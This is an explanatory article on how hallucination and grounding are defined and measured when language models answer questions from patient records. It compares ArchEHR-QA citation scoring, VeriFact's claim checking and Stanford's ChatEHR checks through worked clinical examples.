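# Hallucination in AI answers from patient records: what counts as grounded and how it is measured

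## Answering questions from a patient's record

A patient record is the collection of notes, test results, medication lists and other entries that hospitals and clinics keep about one person. Most are now electronic, so researchers usually call them electronic health records, or EHRs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read parts of a record and answer, in ordinary prose, questions such as why a patient had surgery or whether anyone followed up on a shadow in last year's scan. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and some contain statements with no basis in the record, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Researchers disagree about which statements count as hallucinations, and much of the disagreement is over what makes a statement *grounded*, meaning adequately supported by the record.

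### Who asks, and what the model reads

Many of the people asking questions are clinicians. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, a pilot study, cites a national survey in which 31.5% of US nonfederal acute care hospitals reported using generative AI integrated with their record system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals that handles one patient's record at a time and attaches citations to its claims. Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. About 40% of the tasks called for a summary or synthesis, and 16% for the retrieval of particular information. Another 15% required Scout to evaluate or derive something, so the answer had to go beyond what was written in the chart.

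Patients also ask questions about their records, and since July 2026 eligible US users have been able to connect those records to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Their questions tend to need a different sort of answer. He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* that patients often look up their laboratory results online and then struggle to interpret them. These patients already have the number and want to know what it means, which the record may well not explain.

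What the model gets to read varies as well. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as answering a clinical question about a specific patient at a specific time, using everything in the record up to that point. Its benchmark, BRIE, draws on 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each (one had 9,319). Records are often too long for even the models with the largest input limits to read at once. Developers can give the model the most recent notes, give it only passages that resemble the question (retrieval-augmented generation), or let it run its own searches. All of these can leave much of a long record unread. For 63 of BRIE's 508 questions, the oldest evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back (a token is a word or a piece of one), so one set-up in the study, which read only the latest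 180,000, could not reach it.

At Duke, the user picks a time window to search. Searches over the whole record had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. In mid-2026, Duke replaced the all-time option with a two-year one.

This makes "supported by the record" ambiguous. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears only in a six-year-old note that the model didn't read, an answer that mentions no allergies can agree with everything the model did read and still conflict with the record. The model may also read material from outside the record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 28 physicians tried for a month at a Brussels hospital. It drew on structured patient data, clinical documents and medical literature, so a claim in its answers could be well supported by a source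 other than the patient's chart.

Medical examination questions have none of these difficulties. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score above 90% on MedQA, the best-known test of this kind, which is in the style of the US medical licensing exam. An exam question may describe a patient, but the test-taker can treat the description as true and sufficient, and medical knowledge, not a patient's record, determines the correct option. Medical knowledge alone cannot establish whether a particular patient received his aspirin on Tuesday, and a statement that holds for nearly everyone with his condition may be false of him.

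### Faithfulness and truth

Two distinctions from older research on text generation recur throughout the dispute. The first is between faithfulness and factuality. An output is faithful if it is consistent with a given source, and factual if it fits the real world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) accordingly defines a faithfulness hallucination as any output inconsistent with its source, even a correct one, and a factuality hallucination as any false claim, whatever the source contains. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text given to the model says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

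The other distinction concerns how an unfaithful statement departs from its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination *intrinsic* when a model misrepresents material in the source, and *extrinsic* when it adds material that nobody could infer from the source. It does not count paraphrases or genuine inferences as hallucinations. Later authors often define the two types more sharply. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be verified from the source but may well be true.

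A patient record *entails* a claim if the claim is in the record or follows from it without further assumptions. Any other claim is *unsupported*, and an unsupported claim that conflicts with something in the record is also *contradicted*.

An experiment by Maynez and colleagues also shows that a faithfulness rate alone does not distinguish true additions from false ones. Three annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by four models of the time and some by the BBC's own journalists. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the machine summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated, compared with 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had added things they knew that were not in the article, and the researchers presumed that these additions were true. When the researchers checked the models' extrinsic additions,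 over 90% were wrong. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating true additions but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

A statement about one patient often has no source outside the record to check it against, which is mostly not a problem with news articles. The annotators in that experiment could look up a politician on Wikipedia, and anyone can check a general medical statement in a textbook. But if the record has nothing on whether a man smoked, the person grading the answer usually cannot find out.

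### The ruptured aneurysm

A case from ArchEHR-QA shows how quickly these categories become hard to apply. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) introduced the dataset, which has 134 cases. Its clinical notes are discharge summaries, which hospital staff write when a patient leaves. They come from MIMIC, a set of research databases of real hospital records with the identifying details removed. MIMIC-III supplied intensive care notes for 104 cases and MIMIC-IV supplied emergency department notes for the other 30, all from a single medical institution. Few hospitals could publish their patients' charts, so a resource like this helps researchers repeat one another's tests.

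Soni and Demner-Fushman took the questions from a public health forum, matched each post with a discharge summary that it could plausibly be about, and changed details such as the patient's age to fit. The people asking therefore had no connection with the patients in the notes, and nobody could ask the family or the surgeon to settle a doubtful point.

In this case the post is about a 59-year-old father whose emergency room ultrasound showed an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. He had a "salvage repair" with a tube graft and went home after a month in hospital. His child wants to know why the doctors did this surgery.

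The first two sentences of the note excerpt contain the answer. The man arrived by transfer for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm. He went straight to the operating room, where surgeons repaired the aorta with a 34-mm tube of Dacron, a synthetic fabric, under deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which the team cools the body and deliberately stops the circulation. The next sentence refers the reader to the separate operative note for details, "which included cardiac arrest x2". The rest covers intensive care, later operations to close the chest and abdomen, and a wound that was healing well.

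Soni and Demner-Fushman print two answers to the question: five sentences written by a clinician and three generated by Meta's Llama 4 model. The table sorts and paraphrases the main statements from both answers.

| Statement | Whose answer | Standing against the note |
|---|---|---|
| He needed the repair because his aorta had ruptured | Both | Stated |
| The repair involved a tube graft | Both | Stated |
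| The surgeons used deep hypothermic circulatory arrest | Llama 4 | Stated |
| The rupture required immediate attention | Llama 4 | Follows closely from the emergency transfer and immediate operation |
| Without immediate repair, a patient with this rupture will die | Clinician | General medical knowledge |
| An aortic aneurysm is very serious and its repair cannot wait | Clinician | General medical knowledge, and too sweeping: doctors often just monitor small aneurysms that have not ruptured |
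| The surgery appears to have been absolutely necessary, because he arrested twice during it | Clinician | Doubtful inference |
| The surgery was done to save his life after he had two cardiac arrests during it | Llama 4 | Doubtful inference, with the order of events reversed |

The last two rows look alike, but the mistakes differ. The clinician tentatively treats the arrests as evidence of how ill the man was. That reasoning is weak, since the strain of the operation itself can also stop a heart, but it is possible. Llama 4 gives the arrests as part of the reason for operating, which is impossible because they happened after the operation had begun. The facts in Llama 4's sentence are all in the note, and its citation points to the right place, but the sentence connects them wrongly. Maynez and colleagues would call this an intrinsic hallucination. It is less clear whether the note *contradicts*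 the sentence, because nothing in the excerpt expressly rules it out, and the excerpt does not include the operative note, which might describe exactly what happened.

The clinician's general statements raise a different problem. They broke the dataset's guidelines, under which answer writers were not to introduce or infer anything that the discharge summary does not explicitly state. The statements remain in the published example, with a caution that some sentences may be unsupported. Their inclusion is understandable, because the question was why the patient had surgery, and "because it had ruptured" explains that only to someone who already knows what a rupture does. In one answer to the same question, Llama 3, an earlier Meta model, mentioned only the rupture, the graft and the circulatory arrest. A strict grader would accept that answer, but a worried relative would not learn much from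 it. With a different prompt, the same model added that the surgery was necessary to prevent further bleeding and potential death, which is more helpful but is not in the note.

Even in the older vocabulary, whether a statement like that is an extrinsic hallucination depends on how "extrinsic" is defined. It is one if "extrinsic" means that the source does not contain the information. But *The Map of Misbelief* reserves the word for information that is not grounded in the model's *training data*. The training data of any large model almost certainly covers the dangers of a ruptured aorta, so the statement is not an extrinsic hallucination under that definition.

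### How the definition changes the count

The choice of definition can reverse a comparison, as the two printed answers show. A grader who accepts only what the note supports would fail three of the clinician's five sentences (60%) and one of Llama 4's three (33%), so the clinician would do worse. A grader who also accepts general medical knowledge, and who reads the sweeping sentence about aneurysms as a remark about ruptured ones, would fail only one of the clinician's sentences (20%) and still one of Llama 4's (33%), so the clinician would do better.

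Differences of this kind partly explain why results from separate studies do not combine into a single figure. For *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) searched four databases and narrowed 2,051 records to 21 sources. They did not pool the numbers because the sources differed in design, model, setting, outcome measure and definition of hallucination. They found authors using the word for fabricated content, factual errors, inconsistency with source material, faulty reasoning and false citations, and concluded that this makes it hard to compare findings or estimate how common hallucinations are. A shared definition would hardly have made a combined estimate workable, though, because only five of the sources were empirical, and these ranged from clinical pharmacy cases to medical images. The review also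 covers medicine and medical education in general rather than questions about patient records. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise notes that the definition directly shapes what a general-purpose benchmark measures.

In research on patient records, five views of what should count recur:

- Only what the record entails is grounded.
- A grounded answer uses and cites the right evidence, which ArchEHR-QA tests by comparing the note sentences that an answer cites with those that annotators marked as essential.
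- An answer is right when it matches one that an expert wrote or approved.
- Sound medical inference and general medical knowledge are justified, even where the record does not contain them.
- Errors count according to the effect they could have on the patient's care.

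## The view that only what the record supports is grounded

On the strictest view, a statement about a patient is grounded only if the patient's record entails it. A statement that is true, or that any doctor would assume, can still fail this standard. In the case of the ruptured aneurysm, the standard penalised the more informative answer. Some of the most developed tools for checking AI text against real charts nevertheless start from it, with good reason.

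### Why stay inside the record

The best reason for this view is that the record is the model's only source of information about the patient. When a doctor writes something that appears nowhere else in the chart, the doctor may have heard it at the bedside. Any detail about the patient that the model adds to the record is a guess, even if it is a good one. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* applies this rule to explanations that a language model wrote about patients' risk of returning to the emergency department. If an explanation mentioned that the patient had reported being homeless, the evaluators looked for this in the documentation, so that an inference from demographic data alone would not pass.

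Guesses like that are hard to catch once they are written down. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this with 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. They picked diagnoses that were absent from a patient's record and had one language model add them to an existing note as unresolved possibilities. Other models then summarised the hospital stay from the notes. The main model under test included the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Scores for the overall quality of the summaries did not detectably change. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported possibilities. Seven of those had reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's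 care.

This result is imperfect support for the strict view, because the planted diagnosis was already in the record when the second model read the notes. Checking the summary against the record would not have flagged it. The check has to happen before a model's guess gets into the chart.

Readers can also apply the strict rule themselves. Duke's Scout, as Yeh and colleagues describe it, shows an "evidence card" beside a citation with the original note or result, so a clinician can check the claim against its source without leaving the tool. In principle, this takes only careful reading. Two surgeons might disagree about whether the cardiac arrests in the aneurysm case show that the operation was necessary, but they shouldn't need to argue about whether the note mentions the arrests.

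### Turning the view into a number

The usual way to measure support comes from outside medicine. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. They tested whether a particular source that the reader trusts supports a statement, not whether the statement is true in general. They checked each piece of information separately rather than whole sentences, because sentences by the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 pieces on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A single verdict on a mixed sentence either ignores the supported part or needs a vague label like "partly supported", on which annotators tend to disagree.

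Their unit is the *atomic fact*, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a response *y*, and *C* is the source, the score of the response is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. When the source is a patient's record, the same fraction gives a *support rate*, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Some researchers instead report the share of claims that are unsupported. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for clinical models, includes an "unsubstantiated fact ratio", which divides unsupported factual claims, such as an invented allergy or operation, by all factual claims.

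Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the score, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting all three. Patient records don't, because staff copy old notes into new ones, a diagnosis suspected on Monday may be ruled out by Wednesday, and a patient's exact age rarely matters as much as why he needed a ventilator. Min and colleagues warn against using the score with sources whose text often conflicts.

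### How VeriFact works

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to patient records in *VeriFact*, a system that checks text about a patient against that patient's own notes. They tested it on the "Brief Hospital Course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, rather than on answers to questions, but the procedure would be the same for answers.

VeriFact first cuts the text into passages of at most 128 tokens and then into statements. An ordinary sentence splitter can produce whole sentences, or a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) can rewrite each passage as *atomic claims*, simple sentences that each assert one thing, with a subject, a predicate and an object. Each claim has to make sense in isolation, so the model must replace pronouns and other vague references. It must also take the text at face value, because this step only extracts what the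 text asserts. The example in its prompt is a sentence about Einstein winning the Nobel Prize in 1968 for discovering the photoelectric effect. The sentence becomes two claims, one about the reason for the prize and one about the year, even though the year is wrong by decades.

The patient's notes go through the same process. The resulting statements, which Chung and colleagues call facts, go into a database searchable by both meaning and wording. For each claim, VeriFact retrieves the facts that seem most relevant, between 5 and 50 depending on the setting, and labels each with the type of note it came from. In some settings it also attaches the date and time.

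A language model then judges each claim. It is instructed to treat the retrieved facts as correct and to decide first whether they address the claim. If they don't, the verdict is *Not Addressed*. If they fully support the claim, the verdict is *Supported*. If they address the claim but don't fully support it, the verdict is *Not Supported*, even when they support part of it. The judge has to give a reason for each verdict, and VeriFact then reports the percentage of claims under each label.

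The number of facts retrieved mattered more than any other setting Chung and colleagues varied. Verdicts agreed more closely with those of clinicians as the number rose, and agreement was still improving at 50 facts, the most their hardware allowed. So a verdict of Not Addressed means only that the search found nothing on the subject, and the record may still contain something on it.

To find out whether the verdicts were any good, Chung and colleagues built a dataset, VeriFact-BHC, from the records of 100 MIMIC-III patients. For each patient it has two accounts of the same hospital stay, the original one by a clinician and a new one by Llama 3.1. The discharge summary itself was left out of the reference record; otherwise the clinicians' accounts would have supported themselves. Splitting both accounts in both ways gave 13,290 statements, of which 9,108 were atomic claims and 4,182 were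 sentences. (The release that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* has 13,070.)

Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement, and the pool spent 1,618 hours in total. They used the same three labels as the AI judge and searched a PDF of the patient's notes, much as they would search a chart. They saw one statement at a time and did not know whether a person or a model had written it. The majority label became the reference. For 478 statements, all three clinicians chose different labels. Two more clinicians then reviewed the statement, and another broke the tie if those two disagreed. The best version of VeriFact matched the final labels on the AI-written summaries about as often as individual clinicians matched one another.

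### Thirty claims about one patient

One of the AI-written summaries concerns a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. It runs to six sentences, which the splitter turned into 30 atomic claims. VeriFact's judge found 27 of them Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed:

| Verdict | Claims | Share of 30 | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 27 | 90% | |
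| Not Supported | 2 | 7% | A history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle); intubation because of worsening septic shock |
| Not Addressed | 1 | 3% | Vomiting on arrival |

The support rate is therefore 27/30, or 90%.

The mistake about intubation is the most instructive. According to the summary, the man needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise his blood pressure because his septic shock was worsening. The splitter made a separate claim out of each treatment, and the judge accepted the claim about the drugs. For the tube, the search found several nursing entries showing that staff intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. A busy doctor could easily miss this error, because septic shock is an ordinary reason to intubate someone. Splitting the sentence separated the correct explanation from the wrong one, which a single verdict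 would have combined.

Claims about causes are difficult for the judge too. In another of VeriFact's examples, the claim is that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone led to a patient's altered mental state. The search found seven facts, including a nursing note that mentions the swap. In their notes, the doctors attributed his mental state to infection, and one added that his complicated pain medication may have made it worse. When VeriFact listed the facts in order of relevance, the judge chose Not Supported and cited the infection. When it listed the same facts in order of time, the judge chose Supported and cited the nursing note. The first verdict is correct under the strict rule because none of the facts states that the swap caused the problem. In the second run, the judge apparently treated evidence that the swap happened as evidence that it caused his altered mental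 state.

### Stanford's stricter wording

Stanford's hospitals now use a system related to VeriFact to monitor ChatEHR, a chat tool inside their record system. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that the hospitals apply the strict view both in the instructions to the model that answers and in the check on what it has written.

The system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, tells it to rely solely on the notes it is given. If the notes do not contain the answer, the model should not fill the gap with assumptions or general medical knowledge. It should explain that the information is missing or may fall outside the period the user selected, and it may offer related findings about the same patient. This is sensible, because a clinician who learns that the answer may lie outside the selected period knows to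 widen it. Stanford chose this prompt from three candidates after a physician scored 150 responses to questions about ten patients' records. The questions included diagnostic reasoning and treatment planning, where a ban on general knowledge might be expected to make answers worse.

The check works on larger pieces of text than VeriFact does. Software cuts both the AI text and the record into chunks of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 50. For each chunk of AI text, it retrieves up to 200 similar chunks of the record, or roughly 100,000 characters. That is far more than VeriFact's 50 short facts, but still a small part of the longest records, which run to 20 million tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then decides whether the retrieved text entails every clinically relevant fact in the chunk. Its prompt defines a fact as entailed if the source explicitly states or unambiguously supports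 it. A fact fails if the source lacks or contradicts it, or if a reader would need outside knowledge to work it out.

When a chunk fails, the judge explains why in one or two sentences. A second prompt uses these explanations to sort the unsupported facts into two types and to rate the harm they could do. Shah and colleagues call a statement a *hallucination* if nothing in the source text supports it, such as a procedure that nobody documented, and an *inaccuracy* if it contradicts the source. The second prompt also counts misplaced certainty as an inaccuracy, for example when a "probable" diagnosis becomes a "definite" one. Because this prompt tells the model not to look for further problems, any error missing from the short explanation is not counted.

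The two systems therefore draw their lines in different places:

| How the claim relates to the record | VeriFact | ChatEHR |
|---|---|---|
| The record fully supports it | Supported | Entailed |
| The record supports only part of it | Not Supported | Not entailed; the failing part goes on to be sorted |
| The record contradicts it | Not Supported | Inaccuracy |
| The record has nothing on it | Not Addressed | Hallucination |
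| It follows only with outside medical knowledge | No explicit rule | Not entailed |

At Stanford, "hallucination" refers to only one kind of unsupported claim, which matters when comparing published figures. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses the word in a similarly narrow way. Its automated check of answers against record data flags values that are not in the data as hallucinations and flags contradictions separately.

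Shah and colleagues ran their check only on summaries, which made up 30% of the responses they sampled after the launch. The strict system prompt applied to answers to questions, such as whether the patient had had any recent chemotherapy, but the check did not. They report the average number of unsupported claims per summary but not the total number of claims, so readers cannot calculate what share of claims the record supported.

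### Reading and medical judgement

The strict view is appealing partly because it reduces the need for medical judgment. Some is still needed in practice, because even just reading clinical notes requires interpretation.

Deciding whether a record supports a claim can require medical knowledge from outside the record. In one of the worked examples that VeriFact's prompt gives the judge, a patient's heart scan showed an ejection fraction of 23%, meaning that the main pumping chamber pushes out 23% of its blood with each beat. The prompt labels the claim that he has severe cardiac disease as Supported. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on knowing that a healthy heart's ejection fraction is over 50%. Under ChatEHR's wording, judges could disagree about the same claim, since one might call the support unambiguous and another might object that it depends on external knowledge.

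A second example contains a medical error. The claim is that a patient has poorly controlled diabetes, and her record gives a haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of 6.8%. The model answer is Not Supported, on the grounds that 6.8% is within the normal range. That reason is false, because 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The verdict is still correct, because 6.8% would count as good control in most people who have the disease. A judge that has to interpret results will sometimes misinterpret them, even under a rule against going beyond the record.

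*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) offers a more workable boundary in a prompt for checking clinical notes against the transcript of a doctor's visit. The checker may accept a clinically equivalent term for something in the transcript, so a heart rate of 120 supports "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat). But it may not conclude that a patient has hypertension just because the conversation mentions blood pressure drugs, since doctors also prescribe them for other conditions. The rule still requires medical judgement, but in fewer cases. Describing an ejection fraction of 23% as "severe cardiac disease", for example, falls between naming a measurement and adding a diagnosis.

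### When silence looks like contradiction

Telling whether a record contradicts a statement or just doesn't address it seems like it should be easier. Chung and colleagues want this distinction because a clinician checking a draft note would correct a contradiction, whereas a statement that the record doesn't address might be new information worth keeping.

Yet the distinction is already unclear in the cholangitis example. The judge's explanation for rejecting the history of cardiomyopathy is that the retrieved facts do not mention it, "despite a history of extensive cardiac issues". By VeriFact's definitions, a claim the facts do not mention should be labelled Not Addressed, as the vomiting was. The definitions do not settle how close a recorded fact has to be to a claim before it "addresses" it. The different labels could be defended on the grounds that the record covers the man's heart,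 and so addresses the subject without supporting the particular diagnosis. By that reasoning, however, the record also addresses the vomiting, since the judge accepted that he arrived with nausea and abdominal pain.

The number of errors in each category depends on the definitions used. Under ChatEHR's definitions, the cardiomyopathy and the vomiting would both be hallucinations, and the reason for intubation would probably be an inaccuracy. VeriFact's split of two to one would become one to two, with no change to the summary or the record. The label for the intubation is also arguable, because a patient can be intubated for a procedure and be in worsening shock. Shah and colleagues' own example of an inaccuracy, a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5, also fits their description of a hallucination, because 5.0 appears nowhere in the record.

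The same problem appeared in FActScore. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from one system and classified 23% of them as "page-level contradiction". In one, the system listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. No sentence contradicted the claim, but the annotators reasoned that Wikipedia would have mentioned the role if it were real.

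Clinicians infer things from a record's silence all the time, and often with good reason. If a patient's allergy list contains latex and cefazolin, most would conclude that she has no known allergy to penicillin. VeriFact's prompt includes almost exactly this case as an example and gives the correct answer as Not Addressed. Whether silence counts as evidence depends on whether somebody would have written the thing down, which varies between an allergy list and a hurried nursing note. Judging this requires knowing how hospitals keep records, and a definition of entailment doesn't include that knowledge.

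Explicit tie-breaking rules can help judges reach the same label, even if the rules are a bit arbitrary. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks claims against quotations from clinical guidelines, the judge decides whether a faulty claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that is not in the quotation. A contradiction on any point overrides whatever else the quotation supports, and a judge who cannot decide between two verdicts must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

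The support rate does not depend on how silence is distinguished from contradiction, because both count as failures. The cholangitis summary scores 90% either way. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact agreed more closely with the clinicians when the two negative labels were merged, so the merged figure is safer to report than a separate rate for "hallucinations" or "contradictions".

### What the check cannot see

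Splitting a summary into separate claims can itself introduce errors. One AI-written summary in VeriFact-BHC lists a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, "which showed no evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process, endocarditis, or orbital cellulitis". A reader understands that each test ruled out only what it was suited to rule out, but the splitter paired tests with findings and produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis. This is literally true but makes no sense, because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. Whichever verdict the claim receives, the summary gains or loses credit for something a reader would not take it to mean.

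Splitting can also hide an error in how facts are connected. According to Llama 4's answer about the ruptured aneurysm, surgeons operated to save the man's life after he had two cardiac arrests during the surgery. A splitter might turn this into the claims that surgeons operated to save his life and that his heart stopped twice during the operation. Both claims could pass, and the impossible order of events would be lost. The connection in the cholangitis summary was preserved only because the splitter kept the words "due to worsening septic shock" with the intubation.

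Dates can disappear in the same way. One claim that the clinicians labelled was "She was started on Aspirin." A note from any point in her record might support that claim, even if the original text was about a particular day. Whole sentences keep more of their context, but nearly a fifth of those taken from clinicians' own summaries were fragments, instructions, questions or statements too vague to judge, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same summaries.

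The largest weakness of a support rate is that it does not measure omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* separates errors of commission, where the text contradicts or invents something, from errors of omission, where it leaves out vital information. A support rate is a form of precision, so it measures only the first kind, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matching measure of recall. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that is mostly accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Because a model can raise its score by writing less or declining to answer, they recommend publishing the score with the share of prompts declined and the average number of facts per response.

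Deleting the three failing claims from the cholangitis summary would raise its support rate from 90% to 100%, which is reasonable. But deleting everything except the claim that the patient was a 77-year-old man would also give 100%. The summary would no longer mention his infection, the stent placed to drain his bile duct, or the plan to repeat the procedure in four weeks. If he had asked what would happen next, an answer that left out that plan could pass every check in this section. To catch the omission, someone would first have to decide which parts of the record the answer should include.

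## The view that a grounded answer uses and cites the right evidence

An answer can also pass a claim-by-claim check but fail to answer the question. If the child of the man with the ruptured aneurysm asks why he had surgery, a reply that surgeons closed his chest two days later and that the wound is healing well is accurate but doesn't explain why he had it. Some researchers therefore also require a grounded answer to use the passages of the record that the question calls for and to cite them.

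Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, define grounding an answer as citing specific parts of the evidence to support it. They consider this especially important in medicine, where many readers lack the training to judge an answer.

This view also makes answers easier to score. VeriFact needs an AI judge to assess every claim in every new answer. If experts decide once which sentences of a note are needed to answer a question, a program can score any number of answers by comparing the sentence numbers they cite with the experts' list. The program can also identify which needed sentences an answer left out.

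### Building ArchEHR-QA

Soni and Demner-Fushman began with forum posts that contained words such as "ICU" or "emergency room". Because patients and doctors often describe the same thing differently, the researchers added standard descriptions of diagnoses to both the posts and the hospital notes before searching for matches. For each post, they chose from the ten highest-ranked discharge summaries. If a post asked why a bypass operation was done, a note that did not mention a bypass was unsuitable. The dataset is therefore a weak test of what models do when the record lacks the relevant information.

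They and a licensed clinician then wrote a short version of each question as a clinician would put it, such as "Why did they perform the emergency salvage repair on him?" They also gave every sentence in the note one of three labels:

- *Essential*: the sentence gives critical information, and the answer must use it.
- *Supplementary*: the sentence gives support or context that the answer could do without.
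- *Not relevant*: the sentence contributes nothing meaningful to the answer.

If several sentences give the same critical information, the guidelines make all of them essential. In the aneurysm case, sentences 1 and 2 are essential. Sentence 3, which mentions the cardiac arrests, is supplementary, and the other six are not relevant.

Soni and Demner-Fushman also cut paragraphs that had no relevant sentences, unless those paragraphs gave useful context. The remaining excerpts average 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. A model tested on these excerpts never has to find the right note among hundreds, which BRIE requires.

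Licensed clinicians reviewed the labels and wrote an answer of about 75 words, or five sentences, to each question. They had to cite every essential sentence and could cite supplementary ones.

The reviewers often disagreed about which sentences were needed to answer a question. The clinicians left 77.1% of the 3,450 sentence labels unchanged, and Demner-Fushman, reviewing their version, kept 84.7%. In both rounds, the most common change was from essential to supplementary. Because both reviews started from existing labels, people labelling the sentences from scratch would probably have agreed less often.

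### Scoring the citations

Soni and Demner-Fushman call their score for grounding *Factuality*. The name is confusing, because the score does not measure whether statements fit the real world. It compares the sentences that an answer cites with the sentences that annotators marked as essential. If *C* is the set of cited sentences and *E* is the set of essential ones, then

$$P = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

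Precision, *P*, is the share of cited sentences that are essential. Recall, *R*, is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. A model's headline score is calculated from the pooled sentences of all cases, so cases with many essential sentences count for more. In the strict version of the score, the reference set *E* contains only the essential sentences, while in the lenient version it also includes the supplementary ones.

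Llama 4's answer in the aneurysm case cites sentences 1, 2 and 3. Sentences 1 and 2 are the only essential ones, so the answer's strict precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. Its lenient score is 1.0, even though it gives cardiac arrests that happened during the operation as a reason for operating. The strict score is lower only because sentence 3 is supplementary, and a correct statement citing that sentence would have lowered it just as much.

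Other answers to this question show that the score tracks quality only loosely. One is a sample answer on the ArchEHR-QA website. Another comes from a simple program that Soni and Demner-Fushman used for comparison, which only copies the note sentences most similar to the question. The answer in the last row was invented for contrast.

| Answer | Sentences cited | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Main fault |
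|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | None, though it is brief |
| Llama 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Gives arrests during the operation as a reason for it |
| Clinician | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Weak inference from the arrests; two uncited general statements |
| Website sample | 1, 2, 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Makes the rupture the cause of the aneurysm |
| Copied sentences | 1, 2, 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Last sentence is about intensive care, not the reason for surgery |
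| "Because his aneurysm had ruptured" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | None |

Four answers with different faults all have a strict score of 0.8. The invented answer is correct but scores lowest because it cites only one of sentences 1 and 2, which both mention the rupture, and this halves its recall.

The scoring also treats supplementary sentences oddly. Soni and colleagues say an answer *may* cite them, but citing one lowers precision on the strict version, and omitting one lowers recall on the lenient version. This is why Llama 3 and Llama 4 swap places in the table. Excluding supplementary sentences from both counts would fit the instructions better. Both models would then score 1.0, although the scores still wouldn't reflect Llama 4's mistake.

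### A perfect score for a wrong answer

The clearest example of what Factuality misses involves an 88-year-old woman hospitalized after hitting her head. Her child asked whether the antibiotics she received there were necessary. According to the clinician's answer, staff noticed her oxygen was low and ordered a chest X-ray, which indicated that she was developing pneumonia. She improved right away on intravenous antibiotics.

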